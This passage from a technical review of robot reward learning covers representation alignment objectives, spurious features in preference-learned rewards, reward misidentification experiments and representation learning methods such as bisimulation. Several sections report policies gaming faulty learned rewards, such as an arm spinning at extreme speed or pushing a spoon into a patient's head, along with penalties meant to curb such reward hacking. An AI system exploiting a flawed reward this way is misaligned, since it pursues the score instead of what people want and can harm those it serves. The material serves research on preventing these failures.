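ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ_s ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

Here o_R and o_H are what the robot and the person observe of the same sequence of states s. The matrix F is a linear map that reconstructs the person's features from the robot's as closely as possible. The first term is the squared error that remains after the best such reconstruction, summed over all sequences, and it is small when the robot has captured everything in the person's representation. The second term adds a penalty of λ for each dimension, meaning each number in the robot's representation, to discourage irrelevant content. F has to be linear so that the person's features are easy to recover, which is meant to make teaching easy. There is no separate term for interpretability.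 A robot that has learned F can show the person examples labelled with its estimate of her features, so Bobu and colleagues expect interpretability to follow almost automatically, although the person still has to understand the labels.

Suppose the owner's representation consists of the laptop feature and the tilt. Three made-up candidates for the robot's representation score as follows, where E is the squared error that results when the laptop feature can't be reconstructed.

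| Robot's representation | Reconstruction error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop, tilt | 0 | −2λ |
| Laptop, tilt, curvature of the path | 0 | −3λ |
| Tilt | E | −E − λ |

The objective correctly ranks the first candidate above the second. More generally, suppose that none of the person's features is a weighted sum of the others, and that the robot reconstructs all of them perfectly using the same number of dimensions. Then F is invertible, so the robot's representation is a linear transformation of her features and contains nothing else. A perfect solution to the objective therefore has no spurious features, provided λ is small enough that dropping one of her features never improves the objective.

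Away from that ideal, penalising the number of dimensions does little to keep out irrelevant detail. The penalty adds λ for curvature and the same λ for the time of day, even if curvature tracks the laptop closely in the training data and the time of day tracks nothing. When Bobu and colleagues replotted earlier results with this measure, they set λ to 0.0001, so one more spurious feature would have changed the score by only that amount, but one feature is enough to mislead a reward model. In a neural network, the designer usually fixes the number of outputs in advance, so the penalty is constant and does nothing to keep curvature out of those outputs.

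The penalty can also remove the wrong feature. The robot scores better without the laptop feature whenever E is smaller than λ. Suppose the hand is directly above the laptop in just one state, with the mug upright, and out of range in all the others. E is then 0.3² = 0.09 if distances are in metres, and 30² = 900 if they are in centimetres. If λ is 1, the objective drops the laptop feature when using metres and keeps it when using centimetres, although the owner's wishes are the same. E depends on a feature's units and on how often and how widely it varies, but not on how much the owner cares about it, so the penalty can remove a feature that is rarely relevant but serious when it is.

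Wang and colleagues instead measure minimality by information. They look for the representation that keeps everything useful for control and has the least mutual information with the full state. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Extra content increases it even when the number of outputs is fixed. Bobu and colleagues likewise point to methods that compress information as a promising way to pursue their second desideratum. But the amount of information a detail adds depends on how much it varies. A background with 256 equally likely shades adds 8 bits, while a spurious yes-or-no signal adds at most one, so compression removes busy backgrounds more readily than small, misleading cues.

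Using the person's representation as the target creates a further problem. For the owner who smells nothing, a gas feature does not help reconstruct any of her features, so adding it lowers the score by λ, and the best-aligned robot would ignore its own gas sensor. Conversely, a hurried rater may judge texts partly by their length and would be embarrassed to learn it. Her representation includes length, so the objective requires the robot to capture it.

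Bobu and colleagues do consider robots that know more than the person, for instance because they can see a tool that she can't. They suggest that the robot should teach her with labelled examples until the two share a fuller representation. But the objective favours keeping the gas feature only once the owner knows about the gas, so until then it gives the robot no reason to keep the feature it would need to warn her.

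Which details a minimal representation can leave out also depends on the people and tasks the robot serves. For several people, the review proposes combining their representations, aligning with each person separately, or starting from the combined representation and specialising. If one person sorts apples by ripeness, the combined representation keeps apple colour for everyone. With several tasks, the target representation has to cover whatever matters for any of them, so one that is minimal for one task may be insufficient for the next.

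The review offers no practical way to solve its objective. One obstacle is that nobody can observe φ_H directly, and asking people to label their features across many states takes a lot of work.

### Relevance depends on the reward still to be learned

Suppose an apple-packing robot has hours of recordings but no feedback yet. The recordings would be the same whether its owner wanted to sort by ripeness or by weight, so an encoder trained only on them would be the same too. If the encoder keeps colour, it isn't minimal for sorting by weight, but if it drops colour, it isn't sufficient for sorting by ripeness. More recordings wouldn't help, because whether colour is relevant depends on the reward, which the robot hasn't learned yet.

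Researchers run into this circular problem in practice. Tian and colleagues note that an earlier method, which uses known rewards to separate the relevant parts of an image from the rest, is not feasible when the reward itself has to be learned. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a system that first learns one encoder from many users' recordings and then fits rewards to their preferences. The paper reports the same difficulty at the first step, because unlabelled recordings do not indicate which features to preserve.

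One option is to stop requiring the representation to be minimal. Rakelly and colleagues prove that a representation is sufficient for every possible reward if it keeps as much as possible of the information that helps predict the future. It can discard pure noise, such as static that changes at random between frames, but it has to keep every predictable detail, including a clock on the wall or a train that passes on schedule. They conjecture that no smaller representation is sufficient for all rewards. If they are right, an encoder that is safe for any owner must leave almost all of the selection to the reward model.

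Otherwise, the information about relevance has to come from elsewhere, most simply from rewards that someone has already recorded. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of video frames into four groups, according to whether the agent controls them and whether they bear on reward, and trains the relevant groups to predict rewards stored with the videos. When the researchers changed only the background of a scene, 79% of the resulting change in one task and 74% in another fell in the irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the original representation. This separation is useful, but the result covers only two tasks, and the researchers did not test whether everything that matters stays within the relevant groups. The method also needs recorded rewards, which a robot learning from its owner does not have.

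Designers can supply the information by choosing the features, but according to *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), it is often unrealistic to specify them before a robot enters a changing human environment. Some methods rely on assumptions about the data. For example, the proof in *Factored Causal Representation Learning* requires training environments that differ only in their spurious details, and someone has to know enough about which details are relevant to find or construct such environments.

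The person's own attention is another source of information about which features matter, but it responds to reward, so it may not reveal them all before the robot learns the reward. *Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* (2026) summarises research in which people learned to choose among options with many features. Experiments with eye tracking and brain imaging found that attention shapes how people estimate value, and that feedback redirects their attention. Someone new to the mug robot may start watching the angle of the mug only after the first spill, so if the robot asked her on the first day what matters, she might not mention the angle.

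A language model's general knowledge can fill some of these gaps. The system in *Asking Smarter Questions* describes the task to a language model and asks it several times whether each candidate feature is relevant. If most of the answers are that a feature is irrelevant, the system constrains that feature's weight, more tightly the more the answers agree. The model can supply what people usually care about when they pack apples, but this owner has to tell it that she wants the red ones on top.

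## How irrelevant details enter a learned reward

If an irrelevant detail correlates with a person's choices, a reward model can give that detail weight and still predict all of her feedback.

### The red box and the blue box

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red box. She cares only about size, so colour is a *nuisance feature*, meaning that the true reward does not depend on it.

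Let size be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, let redness be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let the reward be a weighted sum of the two. The large red box then scores w_size + w_red and the small blue box scores 0, so under the Bradley–Terry model

P(large red ≻ small blue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_size + w_red))).

The weights appear only as a sum, so the feedback cannot determine each one separately. Since the person never picks the small blue box, a larger sum always fits the person's choices slightly better. In practice, the sum stops growing because training ends or the designer penalises large weights. Suppose it stops at 2.

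| Weights (size, redness) | P(large red over small blue) | P(large blue over small red) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three settings have the same loss on the training data and on any held-out data collected the same way. They differ only on a pair that the person never saw. The problem resembles the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found in demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the feedback equally well the *feasible set*, and propose choosing whatever does best under the worst-case reward in that set. The boxes tie under this rule, because if neither weight can be negative, the large blue box scores 0 under (0, 2) and the small red box scores 0 under (2, 0). A robot following the rule would avoid a confident mistake, but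 it still could not tell which box to fetch.

If the weights start at zero, ordinary training settles on (1, 1). The two boxes differ by the same amount on both features, so each gradient step changes both weights equally. This is also the solution with the smallest *norm*, or length, so a penalty on squared weights would select it too.

Now suppose the camera software records redness as 0 or 3 instead of 0 or 1. The person's preferences and the information recorded are the same as before, but the fit now depends on w_size + 3w_red, and the smallest-norm solution with the same fit is (0.2, 0.6). A large blue box scores 0.2 and a small red one scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the model now predicts an 83% chance that she wants the small red box.

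In a linear model, scale has this influence because the comparisons leave the weights undetermined. If size and redness also varied separately, enough data would determine both weights whatever the units. In neural networks, scale can matter even when features vary separately. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, created classification data with two features that varied partly independently and amplified the less reliable one. Linear models relied on the two features roughly as an optimal classifier would, but networks with just one nonlinear hidden layer relied too heavily on the amplified feature. In one test, the amplified feature predicted the class 85% of the time and the other 90%, and the bias grew with the depth of the network.

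An image network can favour a feature simply because it takes up more pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the class. The network favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the class less accurately. These were classification tasks, but reward models use the same kinds of network, so a brightly coloured desk that fills the frame could well affect a learned reward more than a small laptop does.

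Hwang and colleagues tested the box example in simulation, using cubes. In each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, and for the test they swapped the colours. On the picking task, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that received the state as numbers ranked 98% of the usual pairs correctly but only 54% of the swapped ones. With camera images, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, which is far below chance, so the model must have been choosing mostly by colour. The drop varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on pushing fell only from 100% to 99% with numerical states, while accuracy on pulling fell from 100% to 5% with images. The researchers' remedy is to have people give a reason with each choice.

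### Chance and systematic correlations

Redness might accompany the preferred box by luck, or because of something in the way the data arose. More data helps only with luck.

Suppose the designer records *d* features that have nothing to do with the task, and in each comparison every feature favours one option or the other as if by a coin toss. A given feature agrees with the person's choice in all *n* comparisons with probability 1/2ⁿ, so on average about d/2ⁿ features match every label. With 1,000 features and 10 comparisons, that is about one feature. With 20 comparisons it is about 0.001. (A feature that always disagrees is just as usable, since the model can give it a negative weight, so the true danger is twice as large.)

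Partial matches fade more slowly as comparisons are added. As a rule of thumb, the largest chance correlation among *d* irrelevant features after *n* comparisons is about √(2 ln d / n). For 1,000 features, this is 0.37 after 100 comparisons and still 0.04 after 10,000. A reward learned from almost any realistic data set will therefore keep some small weights on irrelevant features.

A systematic correlation has a lasting cause, so collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it. If the supplier makes its large boxes red and its small ones blue, every new comparison again depends only on the sum of the two weights, and a million of them would leave (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) tied. When Hwang and colleagues increased the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task, the baseline methods improved only marginally. Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem either, because the correlation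 holds there too, whereas a chance correlation would usually break down.

The remedy is data in which size and colour don't always go together. A few comparisons that separate them are enough in principle, because they add information about w_size − w_red. But if only one comparison in a hundred is between a large blue box and a small red one, training adjusts the difference between the weights about a hundred times more slowly than their sum, so a run that stops early will still end near (1, 1).

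Hwang and colleagues' results suggest that varied data helps, but only partly. They also trained a single model on four tasks, with a large red cube in two and a large blue cube in the other two. With images, accuracy on colour-swapped pairs rose from 5% to 59% for pulling and from 17% to 53% for picking. Accuracy probably didn't rise further because the model also received a description of the task, so it could still learn to prefer red when picking and blue when pushing.

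A shortcut also becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label grows stronger. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found this by varying the correlation and measuring how available the shortcut was to a network.

Feedback that conveys more than a comparison can fail in the same way. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a model trained directly on the numerical true reward in a small grid world, using moves by an expert policy. The model closely matched the true reward on those moves. However, a map of the pixels that influenced its output suggested that it used only the scene after each move, which would mean it could not be computing the true reward. In other situations its outputs were quite different from the true reward, and it would have encouraged the agent to go to an object that destroys the goal. An expert's moves cover a narrow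 range of situations, and many different rewards agree within that range.

### How a tiny weight can dominate

An irrelevant feature with a small weight seems harmless as long as the reward model only predicts choices. In the following invented example, the true reward is progress on a task, from 0 to 1, while the learned reward is

progress + 0.01 × joint speed.

Suppose that progress in the training clips is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that joint speed is spread evenly between 0 and 5, independently of progress. Speed then changes a score by at most 0.05, so it reverses the order of two clips only when their progress is almost equal. The model ranks about 98% of pairs correctly, so a designer would probably be pleased with it.

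Reinforcement learning is not limited to speeds between 0 and 5.

| Behaviour | Progress (true reward) | Joint speed | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good training clip | 0.9 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Poor training clip | 0.2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Completing the task | 1.0 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Spinning | 0 | 500 | 5.00 |

Spinning achieves nothing, but above a speed of about 101 it earns the highest score, more than finishing the task does. Progress can't exceed 1, while the score for speed is limited only by the strength of the motor, so any positive weight on speed will make spinning score higher if the robot can move fast enough. A weight ten times smaller would only raise the required speed tenfold.

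*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point in terms of probability. It splits a learned reward into a true and a spurious component, and shows that optimisation can shift behaviour towards outputs with a high spurious component. If the relation between the two components changes after training, those outputs need not be good. In an example with two possible outputs, optimisation lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training.

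A neural network can also give high scores to unfamiliar situations without any such steady trend. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* describes a world of two rooms, in which an agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The agent that collected the training data rarely visited the outer room, and the learned reward had spurious peaks there. The researchers then froze the reward and trained new agents on it from scratch. Some did well, but almost as many earned nearly zero true reward, much less than the original agent. Averaging five separately trained reward networks prevented this, since their peaks tended not to coincide.

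The same researchers found that a policy's success during reward learning can hide faults in the reward. In a simulated running task, they gave the original policy more training between rounds of comparisons. The original policy performed better, but new policies trained on the finished reward performed worse. The comparisons had become mostly examples of good behaviour, and the researchers think the reward therefore gave little guidance to an untrained policy.

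### Accurate rewards, failed robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a reward model predicts held-out feedback well but leads to bad behaviour when a policy optimises it. Their three main tasks used simulated robots. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm repeatedly scratches a spot on the patient's arm.

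*A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), an early version of the work, includes a control in which a linear reward model received a small set of hand-made features that corresponded directly to the true reward. With 2,000 preferences, the resulting policies succeeded in 99.7% of feeding trials and 90.7% of scratching trials, so preferences can teach these tasks when the features are right. Adding the raw observations to the hand-made features made the results worse, even though it gave the model strictly more information.

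In the main experiments, the network received the simulator's ordinary observations. The researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it while replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. They formed all 52,326 pairs from 324 recordings and used the true reward to label each pair without error. They then fitted the network, which had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and ran reinforcement learning for a million steps.

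| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 98% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 93% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

A policy can behave poorly because the learned reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning failed to find the best policy for that reward. To tell which, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both the bad policy and the good one. The bad policy scored higher in all three tasks (277 against 124 in Feeding, for example), so the learned reward was at fault.

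In a fourth task, the running robot HalfCheetah, the reward learned from the largest data set did, by contrast, correctly score the good policy higher, so the remaining weakness was in policy training. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the model's inputs. This suggests that simple rewards on well-chosen inputs may avoid the problem.

More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 0.06 with 780 preferences to 0.44 with 7,140 and 0.60 with 52,326. Success never exceeded 0.10 in the other two main tasks. Chance correlations may have contributed to the failure in Feeding, but they can hardly explain the failures in the other two tasks.

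To find out what the models had learned, the researchers measured how much each score changed when they changed one input slightly. In Reacher, the score rose a little with the angular velocity of the joints, because states with high velocity happened to have slightly higher rewards in the training data. The optimised arm spun at enormous speeds that the training data did not contain, so this small effect added more to the score than reaching the target could, much as in the invented example.

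The fault in Feeding involved a relevant feature, the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth. The model's score kept rising as the spoon moved in one direction, which rewarded the arm for pushing into the patient's head and past it. The correct reward rises until the spoon reaches the mouth and then falls. Before the mouth, moving in the rewarded direction also brings the spoon closer, and recordings of an arm beyond the head were presumably rare. A definition of nuisance features does not cover this error, because the person cares about the feature.

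Removing the nuisance inputs improved behaviour in Reacher but not in Feeding. This generally helped, but it requires someone to know which inputs are irrelevant.

### Wrong labels, hidden food and scratching

Perfect labels are unrealistic, so Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. One chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities and mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs. Another gave less weight to early moments in a clip, a third skipped pairs in which both clips were poor, and a fourth gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high with all four, but the resulting policies behaved much worse. Some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% produced worse policies than models with 98.5%.

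Comparing the rewards directly helps to explain this. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences that have no effect on the best policy. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels on the training situations (0.136 against 0.165). It was further away on situations that arose during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130), so most of the damage was outside the data normally used to test a reward model.

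The researchers next hid the food from the robot's observations in Feeding. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, because carrying the spoon steadily to the mouth works without observing the food. A policy trained with the reward model succeeded in only 4% of trials, compared with 97% when every relevant feature was observable. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main comparison, so baseline results varied between experiments.

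In this case, a missing feature directly caused the model to rely on irrelevant ones. It gave too much weight to the distance between spoon and mouth, and some weight to a joint angle and two components of the action that are irrelevant to the true reward. The earlier mug robot, which learned to reward tilt after losing its laptop feature, failed for the same reason. But missing information was easier to detect than noise. Even on the training situations, the EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.684, compared with 0.165 when all relevant features were visible.

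In Itch Scratching, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target area, lands far enough from the previous point of contact, and does not press too hard. The observations contained everything needed to check these conditions, but the learned reward still failed to produce scratching when Tien and colleagues added data, enlarged the network, used perfect labels and removed nuisance inputs. Performance rose dramatically once they added one input, "scratched", that indicated whether a valid scratch had just occurred.

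Their explanation is that a network can more easily use a few variables that correlate with success throughout a recording than combine many variables that each matter only in certain circumstances. This would also fit Bobu and colleagues' distinction between features that are recoverable and features that are *easily* recoverable, since the raw observations were sufficient but the model still relied on something simpler.

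### Keeping the policy near familiar behaviour

These errors appear mostly in unfamiliar situations, so Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for leaving familiar ones. They used a *discriminator*, a network that distinguishes situations and actions in the reward data from those that arise during reinforcement learning. They estimated the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, from its output and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the learned reward. None of the multiples they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. Performance even got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. The discriminator stayed fixed during policy training, so it could not adapt to new ways of exploiting it.

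Later work is more encouraging. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a *reference policy* whose behaviour is already acceptable, and assumes that the learned reward is correlated with the true reward under that policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising the learned reward and getting a policy with less true reward than the reference. The method penalises the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy takes each action in each state. The more common penalty compares only the choice of action in a given state, so it can miss a serious change when small differences in action add up to very different situations.

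*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as

λ = σ √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the reference policy. At r = 0.99 the penalty is 0.14σ, and at r = 0.7 it is 0.71σ, so a less reliable reward keeps the policy closer to the reference. With a penalty of this form, optimisation provably improves a lower bound on the gain in true reward. In experiments on several benchmarks, penalties on occupancy led to better true performance than penalties on actions in every environment.

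The guarantee depends on a sensible reference policy and on a correlation with the true reward, which nobody can measure directly. The data of Tien and colleagues included completely random behaviour, so staying close to it would have offered little protection. Fresh feedback on the policy's own behaviour might also help, but it did not solve the problem in their preliminary test.

### Larger models and a physical robot

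The study by Tien and colleagues does not show how often human feedback causes the same failures, because a formula supplied the labels and even the noisy raters followed simple rules. The recordings ranged from expert to random behaviour, which made many pairs easy to rank and probably helps explain the high test accuracy. The networks were tiny by current standards and received a few dozen numbers instead of images.

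Within that small range, using a larger network did not solve the problem. A network with three hidden layers of 256 units came closer to the true reward than the standard network on the training situations (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but was further from it during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). A model with far more capacity and much broader training data might still learn the right features.

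In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's policy on scores from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that estimates from video frames whether a robot has carried out an instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave results much like Robometer's.

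Robometer looked trustworthy on the usual test because it scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time. The overall figure was higher because most failures were of other kinds, which showed little progress of any sort and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty for departing from the initial policy, the optimal policy multiplies the original probability of each outcome by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The initial robot succeeded 17% of the time, opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time and failed in other ways 69% of the time. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose these outcomes have average scores of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.20, and the exponential is exp(2 × score).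 The new rates are then about 34%, 25% and 41%. Success has the highest score, but wrong-drawer failures also become more common because they score much higher than the other failures.

In another task, a robot stacks one cube beside a decoy. The researchers used this reasoning to predict which of three arrangements would lead Robometer to encourage stacking the decoy. Training raised the rate of decoy stacking from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two. The drawer problem also occurred on a physical arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% after training on Robometer, but only to 10% after training on task completion.

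In these cases the irrelevant detail is the movement of an object that the instruction doesn't mention. When Luo and colleagues rescored each attempt using images with the unmentioned objects put back in their original places, the increase in wrong-object failures disappeared. Large reward models can evidently share the weakness of small ones. But the study covers only two tasks, and it compares outcomes with the simulator's definition of success rather than a particular person's wishes.

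### Similar failures with other causes

A robot that carries off the small red box may have a misidentified reward, but other errors can cause the same behaviour and need different repairs.

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose the reward depends only on size, and every large box in training is red. The policy can earn full reward by heading for red things, so if it later meets a large blue box and a small red one, it may take the red one. The correct reward would give that choice a low score, so further training on boxes of mixed colours would correct the policy. A misidentified reward would give it a high score, and the same training would teach the policy to pick red boxes more reliably.

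Causal confusion in *imitation learning* involves no reward. The system learns to copy an expert's actions directly, and may connect an action with something that merely accompanied it, such as the colour of the box. Tien and colleagues point out that extra information can make performance worse in both imitation learning and reward learning. But an imitator has no score to maximise, so its training doesn't push it to spin its arm at extreme speed. Its mistakes appear when circumstances change or small errors accumulate, while optimising a faulty reward pushes a policy towards situations in which the reward is too high.

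A *misspecified hand-written reward* contains a mistake by the designer, who might reward redness because a camera detects colour more easily than size. Optimising it can be just as harmful as optimising a learned reward with the same error. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* cites experiments in which more capable policies sometimes earned more of a faulty hand-written reward and less of the true one. The two kinds of reward differ mainly in how people can find and fix the error. A designer can read the formula and delete the term for redness, but in a learned reward the same preference may be spread over thousands of network weights. Collecting more comparisons of large red boxes with small blue ones will not remove it.

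## Learning features from the environment alone

If a reward model had no information about a box's colour, it couldn't learn from comparisons to score red boxes higher. A robot could try to drop such details before anyone gives feedback, because it can easily record its own camera images and actions. But these recordings don't show what the owner wants, so any method that learns features from them needs a stand-in for her judgement, such as how much of the image a detail fills, how well it predicts the next moment, or whether the robot's actions change it.

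Suppose the mug robot's desk is now by a window, so the camera records traffic moving behind the arm. The owner doesn't care about the traffic, so a good encoder would keep the hand, the mug and the laptop, and discard the cars.

### A formal model of the moving background

Researchers often describe such a scene as an *exogenous block MDP*, a model that comes from *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021). An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model of a task in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here the state has two parts, the task state s and the noise ξ, which evolve independently:

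p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ).

The action a affects only s, and the reward R(s, a) does not depend on ξ. "Block" refers to the assumption that each image can come from only one combination of s and ξ, so an ideal encoder can recover s from any image. The 2021 paper also proves that the optimal value of an action, Q\*, does not depend on ξ, so the robot can ignore the traffic and still act optimally.

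The model defines the noise ξ, but, as with the colour of the apples, someone has to know the reward before they can say which parts of the scene are noise.

The separation also depends on how the robot behaves. In a two-step example, the same paper shows that s and ξ can no longer be separated if the robot's choice of action depends on ξ. For instance, an arm that slowed down whenever a bus passed would link the bus to the mug's later position.

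### Reconstruction and contrastive learning

One early approach trains the encoder together with a *decoder*, a second network that redraws the image from the encoder's output. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and redrawn pixels. Suppose the traffic covers 4,000 pixels and tilting the mug changes 50. If each pixel changes by about the same amount, leaving out the traffic adds about 80 times as much error as leaving out the tilt, so an encoder without room for both will keep the traffic.

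Dreamer, a well-known family of systems that learn a model of the environment and train a policy inside it, relies on reconstructing images. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, attribute its trouble with noisy backgrounds to reconstruction, since textures and noise can crowd out smaller objects that matter. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, give another reason. Dreamer assumes that once the current representation is known, earlier images don't further help predict the current image. The representation must therefore carry anything from the past that helps reconstruct the image, including the leaves on nearby trees.

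Reconstruction works well when nearly everything that moves is relevant. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) compared several methods on simulated robots in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*. A method based on reconstruction generally did best with plain backgrounds, but it fell behind when they put moving circles or natural videos behind the robot. Sun and colleagues note that Dreamer performs inadequately without its decoder, so a method that removes the decoder needs another way to determine what the encoder keeps.

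In *contrastive learning*, the encoder learns to match images instead of redrawing them. The designer makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it in different ways or shifting its colours. Training moves the representations of the two copies together and those of different images apart. For an image x with an altered copy x⁺, a common loss is

−log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(x, xₖ)/τ) ],

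where sim measures how similar two representations are, τ is a scale factor, and the sum runs over all the candidates for the match, including x⁺.

Suppose four candidates all show the arm in the same pose but with different traffic. An encoder that drops the traffic gives all four the same representation, so it finds the right match with probability 1/4 and has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. An encoder that keeps the traffic can bring the loss close to zero. Cropping does not prevent this, because the cars usually remain visible in both copies.

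The encoder learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Random shifts in colour would make it insensitive to the colour of the cars, but in the apple-packing robot they would also remove information about ripeness. By choosing the alterations, the designer judges what is relevant without asking the owner. Zhang and colleagues likewise observe that contrastive losses have no built-in way to determine what a task needs without manual engineering.

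### Predicting the next representation

Another option is to predict the encoder's own output for the next image, which avoids predicting pixels. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, write this *self-prediction* loss as

−log P(φ(x′) | φ(x), a),

where x′ is the image that follows x after action a, and P is a learned model of how representations change. During each update, training holds the target φ(x′) fixed.

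Self-prediction gives the encoder no strong reason to keep the traffic, or to drop it if it is steady. An encoder that ignores the traffic has less to predict, but one that stores a car's position and speed can predict where the car will be next if it crosses the window at constant speed. Self-prediction does discourage storing flickering light, because nothing in the current image predicts it and storing it would raise the loss.

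The encoder can also solve this trivially by outputting the same vector for every image, which makes the next vector perfectly predictable but leaves no information about the image in the representation. This is called *representation collapse*, and researchers use various methods to prevent it. DeepMDP, for example, also trains the encoder to predict the reward at each step, so the encoder has to keep at least the information that the reward depends on.

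### Bisimulation: comparing rewards and futures

*Bisimulation* uses the reward more fully. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. Exact equality is too strict for continuous measurements, so researchers use a distance instead:

d(x₁, x₂) = maxₐ [ (1 − c) |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + c · W(P₁, P₂) ].

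The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second, P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of possible next states after action a, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. If each distribution is a pile of sand, W is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand from state x to state y takes d(x, y) units of work. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the future gets.

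The definition is recursive because W depends on d. One can solve it by starting with d = 0 for every pair and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The values converge to a unique answer because c is below 1.

Suppose two images show the arm, mug and laptop in identical positions, but image A has an empty street and image B has a red bus. The rewards are equal, so the first term is zero. For each action, the mug's next position has the same probabilities in both scenes. We can therefore match each possible future of A with futures of B that have the same mug position and differ only in traffic. These pairs had distance 0 in the previous round, so W is also 0. The distance between A and B stays 0 in every round, however many pixels the bus covers.

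Two more invented images show what information the distance preserves. Suppose the arm has jammed in A, with the mug upright and well clear of the laptop. In image C, the arm has jammed with the mug above the laptop, where the true reward is −1.5. Image D looks like A, except that a small warning light shows the arm is about to swing over the laptop and jam there. With c = 0.9, the distance between A and C satisfies d = 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9d, so d = 1.5. The distance between A and D is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35.

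| Image compared with A | Difference in reward now | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|
| B, a bus outside | 0 | 0 |
| C, the mug above the laptop | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D, a warning light | 0 | 1.35 |

The distance depends on the warning light, which might cover only a few pixels, but not on the bus. It also depends on details that matter to a policy but not to the immediate reward, such as the robot's battery charge.

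Zhang and colleagues turned this distance into a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC. It takes pairs of images from the robot's experience, encodes them as z₁ and z₂, and minimises

( ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂₁, P̂₂) )²,

so that distances between representations come to equal distances in behaviour. Here ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so DBC uses the actions of the current policy. It replaces the true futures with the predictions P̂ of a learned model, and it uses a version of the Wasserstein distance, W₂, that has a simple formula for normal distributions. The encoder, the predictive model and the policy all train in turn.

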